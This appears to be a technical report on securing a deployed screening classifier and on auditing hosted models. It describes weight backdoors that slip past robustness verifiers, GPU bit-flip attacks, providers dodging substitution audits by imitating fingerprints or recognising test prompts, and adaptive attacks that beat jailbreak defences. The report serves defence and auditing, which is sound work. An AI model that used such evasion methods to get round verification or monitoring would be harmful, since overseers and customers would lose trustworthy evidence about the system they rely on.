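Sending alerts to the customer works well when the customer is the victim, as with a stolen key or an agent that exceeds its instructions, but badly when the customer is the attacker. An attacker could ignore the alert or tell a provider such as Anthropic that it was a false alarm, leaving the provider with only the alert and its own records of the account as evidence. Even an honest small firm may have nobody to read alerts at the weekend.

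For a forum where patients discuss their illnesses, the screening company could run the classifier inside a trusted execution environment, delete each post after the verdict, and keep only a pseudonym that changes weekly and a count of blocked posts for each uploader. When a count passed a limit, the forum's moderators, who can already read the posts, would get an alert. This would miss a spammer who spread attempts over several forums, unless the forums agreed to share pseudonyms. To test the monitor, engineers could send a series of test markers that the classifier should block from one account and confirm that the alert arrives, then delete a stored count and check whether anyone notices.

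## Checking that the served model is the tested model

The screening company tests its classifier once and then serves it for months, often on different hardware and software. The classifier that permits or blocks posts may therefore differ slightly from the one whose robust accuracy the company measured. Checking for a difference is harder for a forum, because it can't see which model answers its requests.

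### Arithmetic that depends on the machine

Computers round most numbers. Single precision, a common 32-bit format, keeps 24 significant binary digits, so just above 2<sup>24</sup> (16,777,216) it can store only even numbers. If a program adds 1 to 2<sup>24</sup>, the processor rounds the result back down. Double precision keeps 53 digits and stores the result exactly:

$$2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{in single precision} \\ 1 & \text{in double precision} \end{cases}$$

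The order of the steps matters too. If the program subtracts before it adds, single precision also gives 1.

Every layer of a neural network adds up long lists of products. An accelerator splits these sums among many processors, and the order of addition can depend on the chip, the software library and the number of images in the batch. In some environments, the order changes from one run to the next.

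Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish the theoretical network *f*, which computes with exact real numbers, from the deployed network *r*, which computes in an environment *E*. The environment includes the hardware, the number format, the software and the order of operations. Let *f(x)* list the margins by which the correct label's score beats each of the other scores. For a test image *x\** and a budget ε, the theoretical network is robust if:

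$$f(x) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } d(x, x^*) \le \varepsilon$$

The deployed network may have several possible outputs for one image, because the order of addition can vary. If *r(x, E)* is the set of all of them, the deployed network is robust if:

$$z \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ that } E \text{ can store with } d(x, x^*) \le \varepsilon, \text{ and every } z \in r(x, E)$$

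A robustness certificate normally proves the condition for *f*. The spammer attacks *r*.

### Proofs that miss a backdoor

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a network robust. Many verifiers use interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range and rounds the ends outwards so that the range always contains the exact answer. But the verifier does its additions in one order, and the range may not contain the answers produced by adding in a different order.

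An example from Szász and colleagues adds 512 ones, then 2<sup>24</sup>, then −2<sup>24</sup>. In that order, single-precision arithmetic introduces no rounding error, so the verifier returns exactly 512. A processor that starts with 2<sup>24</sup> rounds away each 1 it adds and ends with 0, so the verifier's result is wrong for this deployment, although it is correct for the theoretical network.

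An attacker who supplies the weights can build such a sum into a network and use its result as a switch. Szász and colleagues did this with a network that reads handwritten digits and was trained to resist small changes. When the switch is on, the network gives wrong labels. The input does not trigger the switch, so the attacker does not have to add a mark, such as dots in the corner, to the image.

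With a switch that detects the number format, the network's accuracy was 98.11% in one format and 0.11% in the other. Another switch detects the order of addition, and the table gives the network's accuracy with that switch in PyTorch and in Flux, a Julia library.

| Images per batch | PyTorch, processor | PyTorch, GPU | Flux, processor | Flux, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% |
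| 10 | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% |

An assessor who tested this network on a GPU in batches of ten images would find nothing wrong, but the network would mislabel almost every image if a service then ran it on the same GPU one image at a time.

Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on their altered networks. All ten configurations missed the switch for the number format and the hardest of the three switches for the order of addition. All ten detected the easiest of the three, and four detected the middle one. Szász and colleagues attribute those four detections to luck, because nothing in those verifiers' methods guarantees them.

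The hardest switch never turned on in any of the eight environments tested, so an operator could object that missing it did no harm. Szász and colleagues reply that a verifier should cover every order a complicated system might use, because nobody can easily list them all. They suspect that finding the worst order is computationally intractable in general. Ordinary interval arithmetic becomes reliable again if the operator can fix the order and tell the verifier what it is.

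These backdoors require a dishonest publisher, but rounding can also invalidate proofs about networks from honest publishers. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) changed only the images. They darkened an image until a verifier could only just certify it, then searched within the permitted amount of change for a version that the running network misclassified. They found such images for several ways of computing the same network in PyTorch. However, the images are extremely close to the decision boundary, and a spammer would rarely need such a precise attack.

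### Certificates that allow for rounding

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) measures how much floating-point execution matters for one fast kind of certificate and then repairs the certificate. The certificate relies on a number *L* that limits how quickly the margin can shrink as the image changes. If the margin is 2, *L* is 5 and the change has a total length of at most 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 1.5, so the label stays the same.

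Murray tested three normally trained image networks in single precision and found false certificates only for changes of about two millionths or less. A search among ordinary image files found none at the budgets researchers normally use. Murray then altered the weights to add a million or more to every value in the last hidden layer and subtract the effect afterwards. This makes almost no difference in exact arithmetic, but in single precision it loses digits, as in the sum with 2<sup>24</sup>. The three altered networks each lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, but they had false certificates for 24, 204 and 370 of their certified test images. The true numbers may be higher, because the search could have missed some.

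Murray's repaired check also subtracts an allowance *R* for rounding, which covers the image itself and every other image within the budget:

$$m(x) - L\varepsilon - R > 0$$

It rejected every false certificate that the searches found. It also rejects some true ones, because *R* is calculated for the worst case. The operator can reduce *R* by running the same network in double precision before deployment and measuring how large its internal values are. The table gives the share of test inputs that each version certifies.

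| Task | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | Allowing for it, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |
| HIGGS (particle physics data) | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| EMNIST, 62 kinds of character | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |

The loss is largest on CIFAR-10 because its inputs are large compared with the changes the certificate covers. The last network in the table has the same architecture and loses about one point, so the network's size isn't the cause.

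The method takes only milliseconds per input, but it covers only fully connected networks, and most image classifiers have other kinds of layer. It also certifies nothing in half precision, a 16-bit format that many services use. A computer has checked the mathematics, but nobody has formally verified the certifying program, which is written in ordinary Python. The screening company therefore can't yet get a proof for a large classifier as it runs in deployment, and has to test the deployed version by attacking it.

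### Quantisation and compilers

Operators often change a classifier on purpose after testing it. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory and time. With a step size *s*, it replaces a weight *w* by the nearest multiple of *s*:

$$\tilde{w} = s \cdot \text{round}(w/s), \qquad \left|\sum_i (\tilde{w}_i - w_i)\,x_i\right| \le \frac{s}{2}\sum_i |x_i|$$

Suppose the weights lie between −1 and 1 and the operator stores them in 8 bits, which makes *s* about 0.008. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs of 0.5, the sum could shift by almost 2 if every rounding error had the same sign. Rounding errors mostly cancel, so a typical shift would be about 0.04.

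Such shifts can change a label only if two scores are close. If no score moves by more than δ, the top score can fall by δ while its nearest rival rises by δ, so the label stays the same whenever:

$$m(x) > 2\delta$$

Most ordinary images are far from the model's decision boundary, so quantisation barely changes accuracy on them. Adversarial attacks push images towards the boundary, and the quantised model may misclassify an attacked image that the original model only just classified correctly. Quantisation can therefore change robust accuracy more than ordinary accuracy. The company can estimate δ by comparing the model's scores before and after quantisation, but only for the images it tests.

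Quantisation can also make a classifier look more robust than it is, because rounding the network's intermediate results can hide the gradients that some attacks follow. An assessor should try both a label-only attack and adversarial images made using the unquantised version, whose gradients are still usable.

Quantisation may also help with verification, because whole-number addition gives the same answer in any order, as long as the total fits in the available bits. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible route to reliable verification, and Jia and Rinard suggest quantised networks for the same reason. A company that quantises a model, then tests, verifies and serves that exact version, may have better evidence than one that never quantises.

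A compiler can change a model's results without changing its weights. It may combine a multiplication and an addition so that the processor rounds once instead of twice, or choose a different method for computing a layer. Jia and Rinard compared five methods for computing a convolution, the operation that slides a small pattern detector over an image, and found that the methods produced different errors. One of the methods, Winograd convolution, is faster but less accurate. Murray avoided running networks through TensorFlow because its single-precision path turns extremely small numbers into zero.

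A signature on the weight files doesn't detect changes in how the model is run. The company could record the compiled program, library versions, drivers, type of accelerator and batch size along with the weights, and repeat its robustness test when any of them changes. A full test takes a lot of computation, so for minor updates it might rerun only a fixed set of images, including many on which the last attack nearly succeeded.

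### Bits that flip in memory

The contents of memory can also change while the classifier is running. Memory chips store bits as electrical charges in rows of cells. If a program reads one row often enough in a short time, neighbouring rows leak charge and some of their bits flip. Researchers first demonstrated this attack, called Rowhammer, on ordinary computer memory more than a decade ago.

*GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated the Rowhammer attack on GPUs. The attacker rents time on the same GPU as the victim, and the two take turns using it. The study found eight bit flips across four sections, or banks, of an NVIDIA RTX A6000's memory. It found none on an A100, which uses a different kind of memory, or on a laptop's RTX 3080.

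Flipping a single bit was enough to ruin each of five ImageNet classifiers. In half precision, five bits of each weight form an exponent, which sets the number's size. Flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. One such flip cut a ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.08%. The researchers could not choose which weight to hit, but they made up to 50 random attempts per classifier, and about eight were usually enough. Flips in less important bits changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

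An operator would quickly notice a classifier that gets everything wrong, but if a classifier with only two labels started to permit everything, the first complaints could take hours to arrive. To catch this sooner, the screening company could send a few known forbidden images through the service every minute. It could also periodically recompute the hash of the weights in the GPU's memory, since a hash checked only at loading can't reveal changes made later.

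*GPUHammer* and NVIDIA both recommend error-correcting code (ECC), extra bits that let the memory repair a single flip in each small block. On the A6000, ECC slowed machine-learning programs by 3–10% and took up about 6.5% of the memory. This advice became less reassuring when Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found a way to cause far more flips. They read the rows next to the target much more often than the decoy rows that divert the memory's built-in defence. The table gives flips per gigabyte with ECC off.

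| Attack | GPU | Flips per GB |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |

With so many bit flips, some fall in the same block. ECC can detect two flips in a block but not repair them, and three can make it "correct" the data to the wrong value. With ECC on, the A6000 hit an unrepairable error about once an hour, and each one made the GPU unusable until a reset. Lin and colleagues estimate one such error every 20 minutes for the A5000. Recovery in a cloud can take up to 20 minutes, so an attacker could keep a server with that GPU offline about half the time.

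They also used flips to take control of the machine while ECC was on. The GPU keeps running for about ten milliseconds after it detects a double flip, and the attacker's program can use the corrupted data in that time. An earlier attack, *GPUBreach* (2026), had already used flips to read and write any of the GPU's memory, though without ECC. For a screening classifier, that may be worse than lost accuracy, because an attacker who can read all the memory can copy the weights.

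Lin and colleagues tested only workstation GPUs of one generation, all with GDDR6 memory. The A100 resisted the 2025 attack, but that attack was much weaker than theirs. According to *GPUHammer*, NVIDIA's confidential mode and its option to divide a GPU's memory between users keep different tenants' data out of the same memory bank, which blocks the tampering shown in the paper. A dedicated accelerator should do the same. An operator who shares workstation GPUs between tenants should keep ECC on, because it still stops single bit flips, and should treat repeated memory errors as a possible attack.

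### What a dishonest provider can hide

The company can inspect its own servers, but its customers have to trust its promise of service integrity, which means serving the agreed model and billing honestly. The formal definition allows the served answers to differ from the promised model's by up to a tolerance η.

A provider who wants to save money can break this promise a little at a time. Suppose it sends a share ρ of requests to a cheaper model *M′* and the rest to the promised model *M\**. If *D* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any set of answers, then:

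$$S = (1-\rho)M^* + \rho M' \quad \Rightarrow \quad D(S, M^*) = \rho\, D(M', M^*)$$

If a provider sends 10% of requests to a cheaper model (ρ = 10%) and the distance between the two models is 0.4, the served answers are 0.04 from the promised ones overall. A tolerance of 0.05, meant for harmless numerical differences, would allow this substitution. If the cheaper model costs a tenth as much to run, the provider saves 9% of its computing bill.

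Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and regulations and found that none covers service integrity from the customer's side. Customers need the provider's cooperation to adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a dishonest provider. Without it, they can only test the model's answers.

### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this check as a two-sample test, a statistical test of whether two sets of data come from the same source. The customer sends each prompt in a set to the service several times and collects the answers. A trusted copy of the model answers the same prompts. If the service runs the promised model, its answers should resemble the copy's answers about as much as the copy's answers resemble each other.

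To measure resemblance, the researchers line up two answers and count the positions where they have the same token. With *k* as this count, *P* as the copy and *Q* as the service, their statistic is:

$$\text{MMD} = E[k(P,P')] + E[k(Q,Q')] - 2\,E[k(P,Q)]$$

Suppose two answers from the copy agree in 12 positions on average, two from the service agree in 14, and one from each agree in 9. The statistic is 12 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 8, whereas it would be close to zero for identical models. To judge whether 8 is too large to be chance, the customer can pool the answers, randomly split them into two sets of the original sizes many times, and count how often the statistic is at least 8.

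With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected a typical alteration, such as quantisation or a hidden watermark, 77.4% of the time. It was much worse at distinguishing half precision from single precision. It always detected a swap between different models unless both belonged to the Llama family. For the Llama pairs that Gao and colleagues describe, it detected about three-quarters of swaps.

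In summer 2024, researchers tested 31 endpoints at which nine companies offered four Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. If every endpoint had served those weights faithfully, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would have flagged one or two. Some of the eleven were further from the published weights than a completely different model would have been. The test doesn't show whether a provider quantised the model, added a watermark or made a mistake in its software, and only some of these would be dishonest. The results are also more than two years old.

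Newer audits have higher reported detection rates. *KBF* (2026) sends an endpoint questions at the edge of a model's knowledge and compares the answers with those from the developer's official service. Even wrong answers help if the real model makes the same mistakes consistently. In a test with 16 commercial endpoints, it caught all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons where the endpoint served the genuine model. With only 16 such comparisons, however, a method with a 17% false-alarm rate would still raise none about one time in twenty.

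Providers can adapt to audits. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites GhostPrint, research in which a weaker model learned to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint. A provider could also recognise test prompts and send only those to the real model. Customers should therefore audit from ordinary accounts, with prompts that resemble their usual traffic, and keep the prompts secret.

### Why honest providers look dishonest

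A customer who required the served model's outputs to match the tested model's exactly would accuse honest providers of swapping models, because language models choose tokens partly at random. Even with the randomness turned off, a rounding difference can decide a near-tie between two tokens and change the rest of the output.

Providers also choose settings that they rarely document, such as the amount of randomness, penalties for repeating words, and a default system prompt. *AgentProv* (2026) found that providers' system prompts can cause text-based tests to wrongly indicate that an honest provider has swapped models. *AgentProv* compares which tools a model calls, which depends less on those prompts, and it distinguished all 630 pairs of models it tested.

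*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, keeps to text but allows for the settings. The auditor needs the promised model's weights, and uses them to score how surprising each answer is. For token *t*, let *s* be its surprisal (the less likely the token, the higher), *H* the surprisal that the model would produce on average at that point, and σ² its variance. The score for the whole answer is:

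$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

An honest provider's settings tend to make all its answers a little more or less surprising. The auditor cancels this by adjusting the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, until the scores average about zero. If the provider has substituted another model, some answers stay very surprising after this adjustment. The auditor counts the answers with *z* above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than honest settings would normally produce.

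The study tried this on 26 endpoints that were presumed honest based on their documentation and a short test. No endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. The table gives the chance that an audit of 200 requests detects a provider that swaps 10% of its answers. An audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took a few minutes on a GPU.

| Promised model | Substitute | Short answers, fixed settings | Ordinary requests |
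|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B | 89% | 100% |

For ordinary requests, the same substitute model was fairly easy to detect when one host served it and undetectable when another did. The hosts' default settings may explain the difference. If so, a dishonest provider could choose settings that make a substitute harder to detect.

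*API-TAIL* reports a detection rate of zero for Gao and colleagues' test on the short answers. This doesn't really contradict the 2024 paper, which used the test to detect any difference from one reference, and mostly to detect complete replacement. The 2026 study required the test to tolerate a range of honest settings and still detect a 10% swap, and it used a version adapted by the makers of the rival method. Cheating is harder to detect when the test must tolerate more honest variation.

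Repeated audits make false alarms a practical problem. If a customer audited the worst of those 26 endpoints every month and the results were independent, the chance of at least one false accusation in a year would be 58%. A customer should treat an alarm as a reason to run a larger audit and ask the provider about its settings.

Part of the dispute is about which number formats a provider can use for the weights and still claim to serve the tested model. *API-TAIL* accepts endpoints that store weights in 8 bits and excludes those that use 4, while Gao and colleagues count 8-bit weights as an alteration. A contract could settle this by specifying the format. Contracts for safety classifiers should do so, because the robustness figure applies only to the version that was tested.

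### Evidence from inside the service

Better evidence requires more cooperation from the provider. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that many checks need a model's internal values or trusted monitoring software, which customers of a hosted service don't have. The main options differ in what the provider must supply and what they establish.

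| Method | What the provider must do | Cost | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test | Nothing | Under $1 in the 2024 audits | Answers to the test prompts resemble the promised model's |
| Activation fingerprint, such as TOPLOC | Keep a short record with each answer | Low for the provider; the checker needs the weights and an accelerator | The promised model processed this text |
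| Zero-knowledge proof, such as zkLLM | Compute a proof for each answer | Far more computation than the answer itself | Particular weights produced this output |
| Attestation | Run the service in trusted hardware | Some lost speed | Approved software was present at startup |
| Proof of execution | Recompile the software and run it in trusted hardware | 1.07–2.13 times the running time for simple classifiers | The requested model produced this output |

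TOPLOC has the provider save a compact summary of the largest activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes on the way to its answer. A checker with the same weights can process the finished text in a single pass, which is much faster than generating it token by token, and compare its own summary with the provider's. The comparison allows for rounding, so differences between GPUs shouldn't cause false alarms. A dishonest provider could write the answer with a cheaper model and then run the real model once over the text to get a valid summary. To catch this, the checker would also need to test whether the real model was likely to choose those tokens. The known-seed check that Rinberg and colleagues proposed against weight theft could do this if the provider discloses the seed.

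A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation was correct without revealing its secret inputs, which in zkLLM are the model's weights. The provider publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without disclosing them, and proves that the output follows from those weights. The customer doesn't have to trust the hardware. The proof works with whole numbers, which removes disputes about rounding, but the provider then has to serve the whole-number version of the model. An assessor would have to test that version's robustness and confirm that the commitment belongs to it.

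The main obstacle is the computing time that proofs require. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) cites a method for proving that someone trained a logistic regression correctly, which took 518–4,200 times as long as the training. This is only a rough indication of how long it would take to prove a single answer, which is a different task, but logistic regression is one of the simplest classifiers.

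Attestation adds much less overhead, but a check at startup won't detect an intruder who later alters the weights in memory or, if several models share the machine, manipulates the router that directs requests to them.

Chantasantitam and colleagues present EVOLVE, which links each answer to the model that produced it. Their compiler tool inserts a check before nearly every instruction that writes to memory. A monitor inside the protected machine records which model the customer requested and watches the memory where the answer will be written. If any other code writes there, the monitor marks the run as invalid. The hardware then signs a report covering the input, the output and this mark.

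In EVOLVE's tests, requests took 1.07 times as long on average with decision trees and 2.13 times as long with small neural networks. These tests are weak evidence of how much EVOLVE would slow a large model on a GPU. EVOLVE's threat model excludes physical attacks, so someone who extracted a processor's signing key, as in TEE.fail, could forge its reports.

### Recognising a classifier by its mistakes

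A forum can check the screening classifier more easily than an auditor can check a language model, because an image should get nearly the same score every time. But most competent classifiers agree on ordinary images, so a few hundred matching labels are weak evidence that the served model is the tested one.

Adversarial examples are better test images. A change that fools one classifier often fails on another, so the pattern of wrong answers can identify the classifier. An assessor with white-box access could prepare 20 images that fool the tested version and give them to the forum. In Djilani and colleagues' tests, the eight successful transfer attacks on an ordinary network had success rates from 44% to 90%. If each image had a 44% chance of fooling a substitute, all 20 would fool it in less than one in ten million audits. At 90%, all 20 would fool it in 12% of audits, and more often if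 the images tend to succeed or fail together.

The images should fool the classifier by a clear margin, because otherwise harmless rounding could change the result. A quantised copy of the right classifier would probably make the same mistakes and pass. To detect the copy, the forum would need exact scores, which the company may not want to share. The forum also has to guard the images, because any forbidden image that the classifier permits is a working attack on the service.

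## Combining the defences and testing the whole service

The screening company doesn't have time to add every protection at once. Suppose it has 45 days of engineering time this year. That figure and all the time estimates below are illustrative.

### What to secure first

Authentication on every endpoint comes first because the gateway's limits depend on it. Protecting the weights comes next because a leak would also undermine those limits. The order of the remaining controls depends on how much damage each one prevents relative to its cost.

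| Control | Attacker stopped | Assumption | Cost (illustrative) | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication on every endpoint | Strangers | The company knows all its endpoints | 5 days | Send requests without a key from outside the network | The engine ran requests that the gateway never logged |
| Few copies of the weights, short-lived keys, an egress limit | Thieves | No forgotten copies exist | 8 days | Try to send out a dummy weight file | Someone read the weights when no engine was restarting |
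| A signed permit from the classifier for every request | Anyone who finds an unscreened route | The engine checks every permit | 6 days | Send the test marker by every route, with the classifier on and off | The engine ran a request that had no verdict |
| Pinned, signed, tensor-only model files | Publishers who hide code in a model | The signing key is safe | 5 days | Offer the server an altered folder | A production server contacted the public hub |
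| Labels without scores, and a limit per uploader | Query attackers | New accounts cost something | 4 days | Spread a search over 20 accounts | Many new accounts upload a few images each |
| Private caches, except for the common instructions | Rival forums | The engine keeps tenants' cached text apart | 2 days | Time the same prompt from two tenants | The second reply regularly starts sooner |
| Adversarial training | Anyone who alters images, including thieves | Real attacks resemble the tested ones | 15 days | Attack the deployed version with and without its weights | Moderators find altered images that it permitted |
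| Stateful detection | Query attackers with many accounts | Trial images resemble one another | 10 days | Repeat a search with noise added | Flags stop, or honest users complain |
| A TEE | The cloud firm's staff | Nobody tampers with the hardware | 12 days, and a slower service | Request the weight key from altered software | The key service released a key at an unscheduled time |

The first seven rows take all 45 days. Stateful detection ranks below adversarial training because attackers have already evaded one well-known detector by adding noise, whereas a more robust classifier stays more robust after a leak. The TEE is last because the cloud firm's staff have little reason to help a spammer. A company that screens posts for a patients' forum could reasonably rank the TEE higher.

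### One attack on three configurations

Suppose a spammer has *N* forbidden images. Let *v* be the share for which some small enough change would make the classifier permit the image, and *s* the share of those errors that the spammer manages to find. If each query has the same chance *h* of finding an error that exists, and the spammer can send *n* queries per image, then:

$$\text{images that pass} = N\,v\,s, \qquad s = 1 - (1-h)^n$$

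All the numbers in this example are illustrative. The spammer has 100 images, and *v* is 40%.

In the first configuration, a developer has left open an endpoint that returns scores. With scores, *h* is 0.2%, and the spammer gives up on an image after 5,000 queries. At 50 queries a second, the whole search takes less than two hours, most of it spent on the 60 images that have no error to find.

In the second, uploaders need accounts and see only whether a post appears, which halves *h* to 0.1%. A detector with a global store bans the account after 40 similar images and rejects further versions until the store resets the next day.

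In the third, the weights have leaked. The spammer searches with gradients on their own computer and uploads only finished images.

| Configuration | Queries per image | Errors found | Images that pass | If *v* were 20% | What still limits the spammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open endpoint | Up to 5,000 | Nearly all | 40 | 20 | Robustness and patience |
| Accounts, limits and detection, for one day | 40 | 3.9% | 1.6 | 0.8 | Robustness, hidden scores, the detector and the price of accounts |
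| The same, for 30 days | 1,200 | 70% | 28 | 14 | The same, although the spammer needs about 2,500 accounts |
| Leaked weights | None while searching | All (assumed) | 40 | 20 | Robustness |

After the leak, the spammer uploads 40 images that look nothing alike, each only once, so the detector has no sequence to find. A limit of 50 uploads a day lets one account post them all in a day, and a stricter limit would only spread them over more days. Hiding the scores doesn't help, because the spammer can compute them. The company can no longer influence *s*, so only *v* still determines how many of the spammer's images can pass. *v* depends on the classifier itself, and halving it halves the damage in every row.

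The open endpoint ends up as bad as the leak in this example because the formula assumes that a long enough search finds every error. Real searches often stall, so the true number would probably be lower. The one-day result depends most on the assumed attack. If a better method found half the errors within 40 queries, 20 images would pass on the first day instead of one or two.

### Why guarantees fail to add up

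The calculation assumes that the controls do not affect one another. In a real service, one control can break an assumption behind another's guarantee.

The clearest example concerns differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can affect a trained model. Let *D* and *D′* be training sets that differ in one record, *M* the training method, *S* any set of possible results and δ a very small probability. With λ as the privacy budget (usually written ε):

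$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\lambda} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A smaller λ means more privacy. If λ is 1 and we ignore δ, adding one person's photograph can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely.

Developers also commonly delete near-duplicates before training, since models memorise repeated examples. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, combined the two protections and made privacy worse. They added 256 altered copies of one target photograph to the training data. Each copy was similar enough to count as a duplicate of the target, but not of the other copies. If the target was in the data, the deduplication program deleted the copies. Otherwise the copies stayed, and the model learned them. An attacker could therefore test the model on the copies to work out whether the target was in the data.

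The privacy proof allows for a change of one record, but here one record changed 256. When the proof gave a λ of 1, 1.5 or 3, the researchers estimated that the real value was at least 7.5, 17 or 22, respectively. A λ of 7.5 permits a factor of about 1,800. The researchers trained only 128 models, too few to observe such extreme odds directly, so the exact figures presumably depend on a statistical fit. The failure itself follows from the design, because the proof was correct for the data that reached the training program but did not cover the data the developer had collected.

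Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend deduplication, because models trained on data with duplicates leak more in practice. The screening company, whose forums send it the same memes many times, should therefore deduplicate, but it should not promise its users the λ from the training software.

Output filters can also leak information about the training data. Some services use a filter to stop a language model from repeating its training data word for word. If the model produces a passage, that passage can't be on the filter's list. To check whether a guessed passage is on the list, an attacker repeats it several times in the prompt, which normally makes a model continue the pattern. If the model still doesn't complete the passage, the filter has probably blocked it, which suggests that the passage is in the training data.

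The researchers put 1,000 secret login keys into such a filter but did not train the model on them, so the model could not have leaked them by itself. Their attack guessed one token at a time and recovered about 90% of the keys, using roughly 340,000 queries per key. They had built the filter for this test themselves, but they also used GitHub Copilot's real filter to infer that Copilot's training data ended in October 2021.

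The same problem affects a detector that compares everyone's images. Debenedetti and colleagues sent such a detector 1,000 images that other users had already submitted and 1,000 new ones. It rejected all of the first group and none of the second, so an attacker could tell which images other people had sent. On a patients' forum, someone could use this to check whether a particular photograph had been uploaded. Keeping a separate store of images for each forum would stop outsiders from checking, but a spammer could then spread a search over several forums.

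It is an open question whether a trusted execution environment (TEE) prevents timing leaks when tenants still share caches. Another tenant, such as a rival forum, could learn about other tenants' prompts from the timing of its own replies, without access to the engine's memory. If confidential mode delays every reply by the same amount, replies to cached prompts will still start sooner than replies to new ones by the same margin, so the leak should remain.

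Attestation wouldn't reveal the problem, because the approved engine is running as approved. The company could include the cache settings in the measured software so that a forum could confirm that tenants' caches are separate. Zhou and colleagues use this combination as their example of what none of the 120 studies they reviewed had tested, so the size of the leak in practice is unknown. They conclude that any security claim should state which layers of the service it covers and which boundaries it assumes.

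Researchers have done more to test combinations of defences inside the model. In *Landseer*, Sharma, Agbozo and colleagues (2026) tested more than 700 combinations on a small image classifier. They compared 15 pairs with earlier research and found conflicts in eight, meaning that at least one defence or measure of performance got noticeably worse. Six of the eight involved methods for resisting adversarial examples. For instance, adversarial training conflicted with differential privacy and with watermarks that prove who owns a model.

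It also clashed with backdoor removal, which matters to a company that builds on downloaded weights. An earlier team had predicted that those two methods would work together, but its own experiment showed otherwise. Order can matter too. When watermarking and the removal of unusual examples both came before adversarial training, swapping those two steps made the watermark much easier to detect without affecting the other defence. Some defences helped others. For example, removing unusual examples first improved adversarial training.

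Sharma and colleagues got only 11 of the 35 defences they collected working, and they kept each one's original training settings, which may have caused some of the conflicts. Their results may not carry over to a large classifier, but they are a good reason to measure robust accuracy again after adding any other defence to the model.

### Testing the service as deployed

An assessor should attack the service that customers use, or an identical copy, with its real gateway, preprocessing, batch sizes and compiled classifier. The nine controls in the first table can be on or off in 512 combinations, which is too many to test realistically, but they form only 36 pairs. The assessor can start with pairs that share data or memory, such as the detector's store and users' privacy, or the TEE and the prompt cache.

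The testers should know how the defences work. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which researchers designed attacks for twelve defences against jailbreaks and malicious instructions. The attacks got past all twelve, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Of the 20 such defences in the review, only five had been fully tested against an attacker who adapts.

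A test result should also be reported with the resources the testers had. Suppose, for illustration, that testers try to get 200 forbidden images through. With one account and 40 queries per image, they succeed with two. With 50 accounts, 2,000 queries per image and 10 hours on one GPU, they succeed with 31. With the model's weights and the same 10 hours, they succeed with 80. Publishing only the first result would be accurate but misleading. Even if none of the 200 images had passed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

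Some tests check the company's staff and procedures. To rehearse revocation, an engineer creates a test key, uses it to create a second one, and reports the first as stolen. Colleagues have to find and cancel both, and the drill ends when neither key works. If that takes six hours and the stolen key allows 50 queries a second, a thief could send more than a million queries in that time. Engineers often discover in these drills that the gateway caches old permissions for longer than they thought.

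To rehearse rollback, the company replaces the current classifier with the previous one under normal load. At a million posts a day, a faulty classifier processes about 42,000 posts for each hour that rollback is delayed. The old weights need their own thresholds, preprocessing and compiled program, and the company has to clear any stored verdicts from the faulty version. In a TEE, the old version can start only if the key service still accepts its software's measurement, but accepting every old measurement would let an intruder start a version with a known flaw. The company could keep one earlier version on the approved list and check each month that it still runs.

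Neither drill would undo a leak of the weights, so the company also needs a replacement classifier built from a different public model and different data. It should measure in advance how many images crafted to fool the current classifier also fool the replacement.

### What standards and the law require

This table lists several published frameworks that could guide such an assessment, of which only the last two are law. OWASP is a non-profit group that publishes security guidance for software, and MITRE is an American research organisation. The descriptions follow Zhou and colleagues, who consulted the OWASP list and ATLAS in November 2026.

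| Document | What it covers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Ten risks, including malicious instructions, leaks of system instructions, the supply chain and uncontrolled costs | Voluntary; 2025 edition |
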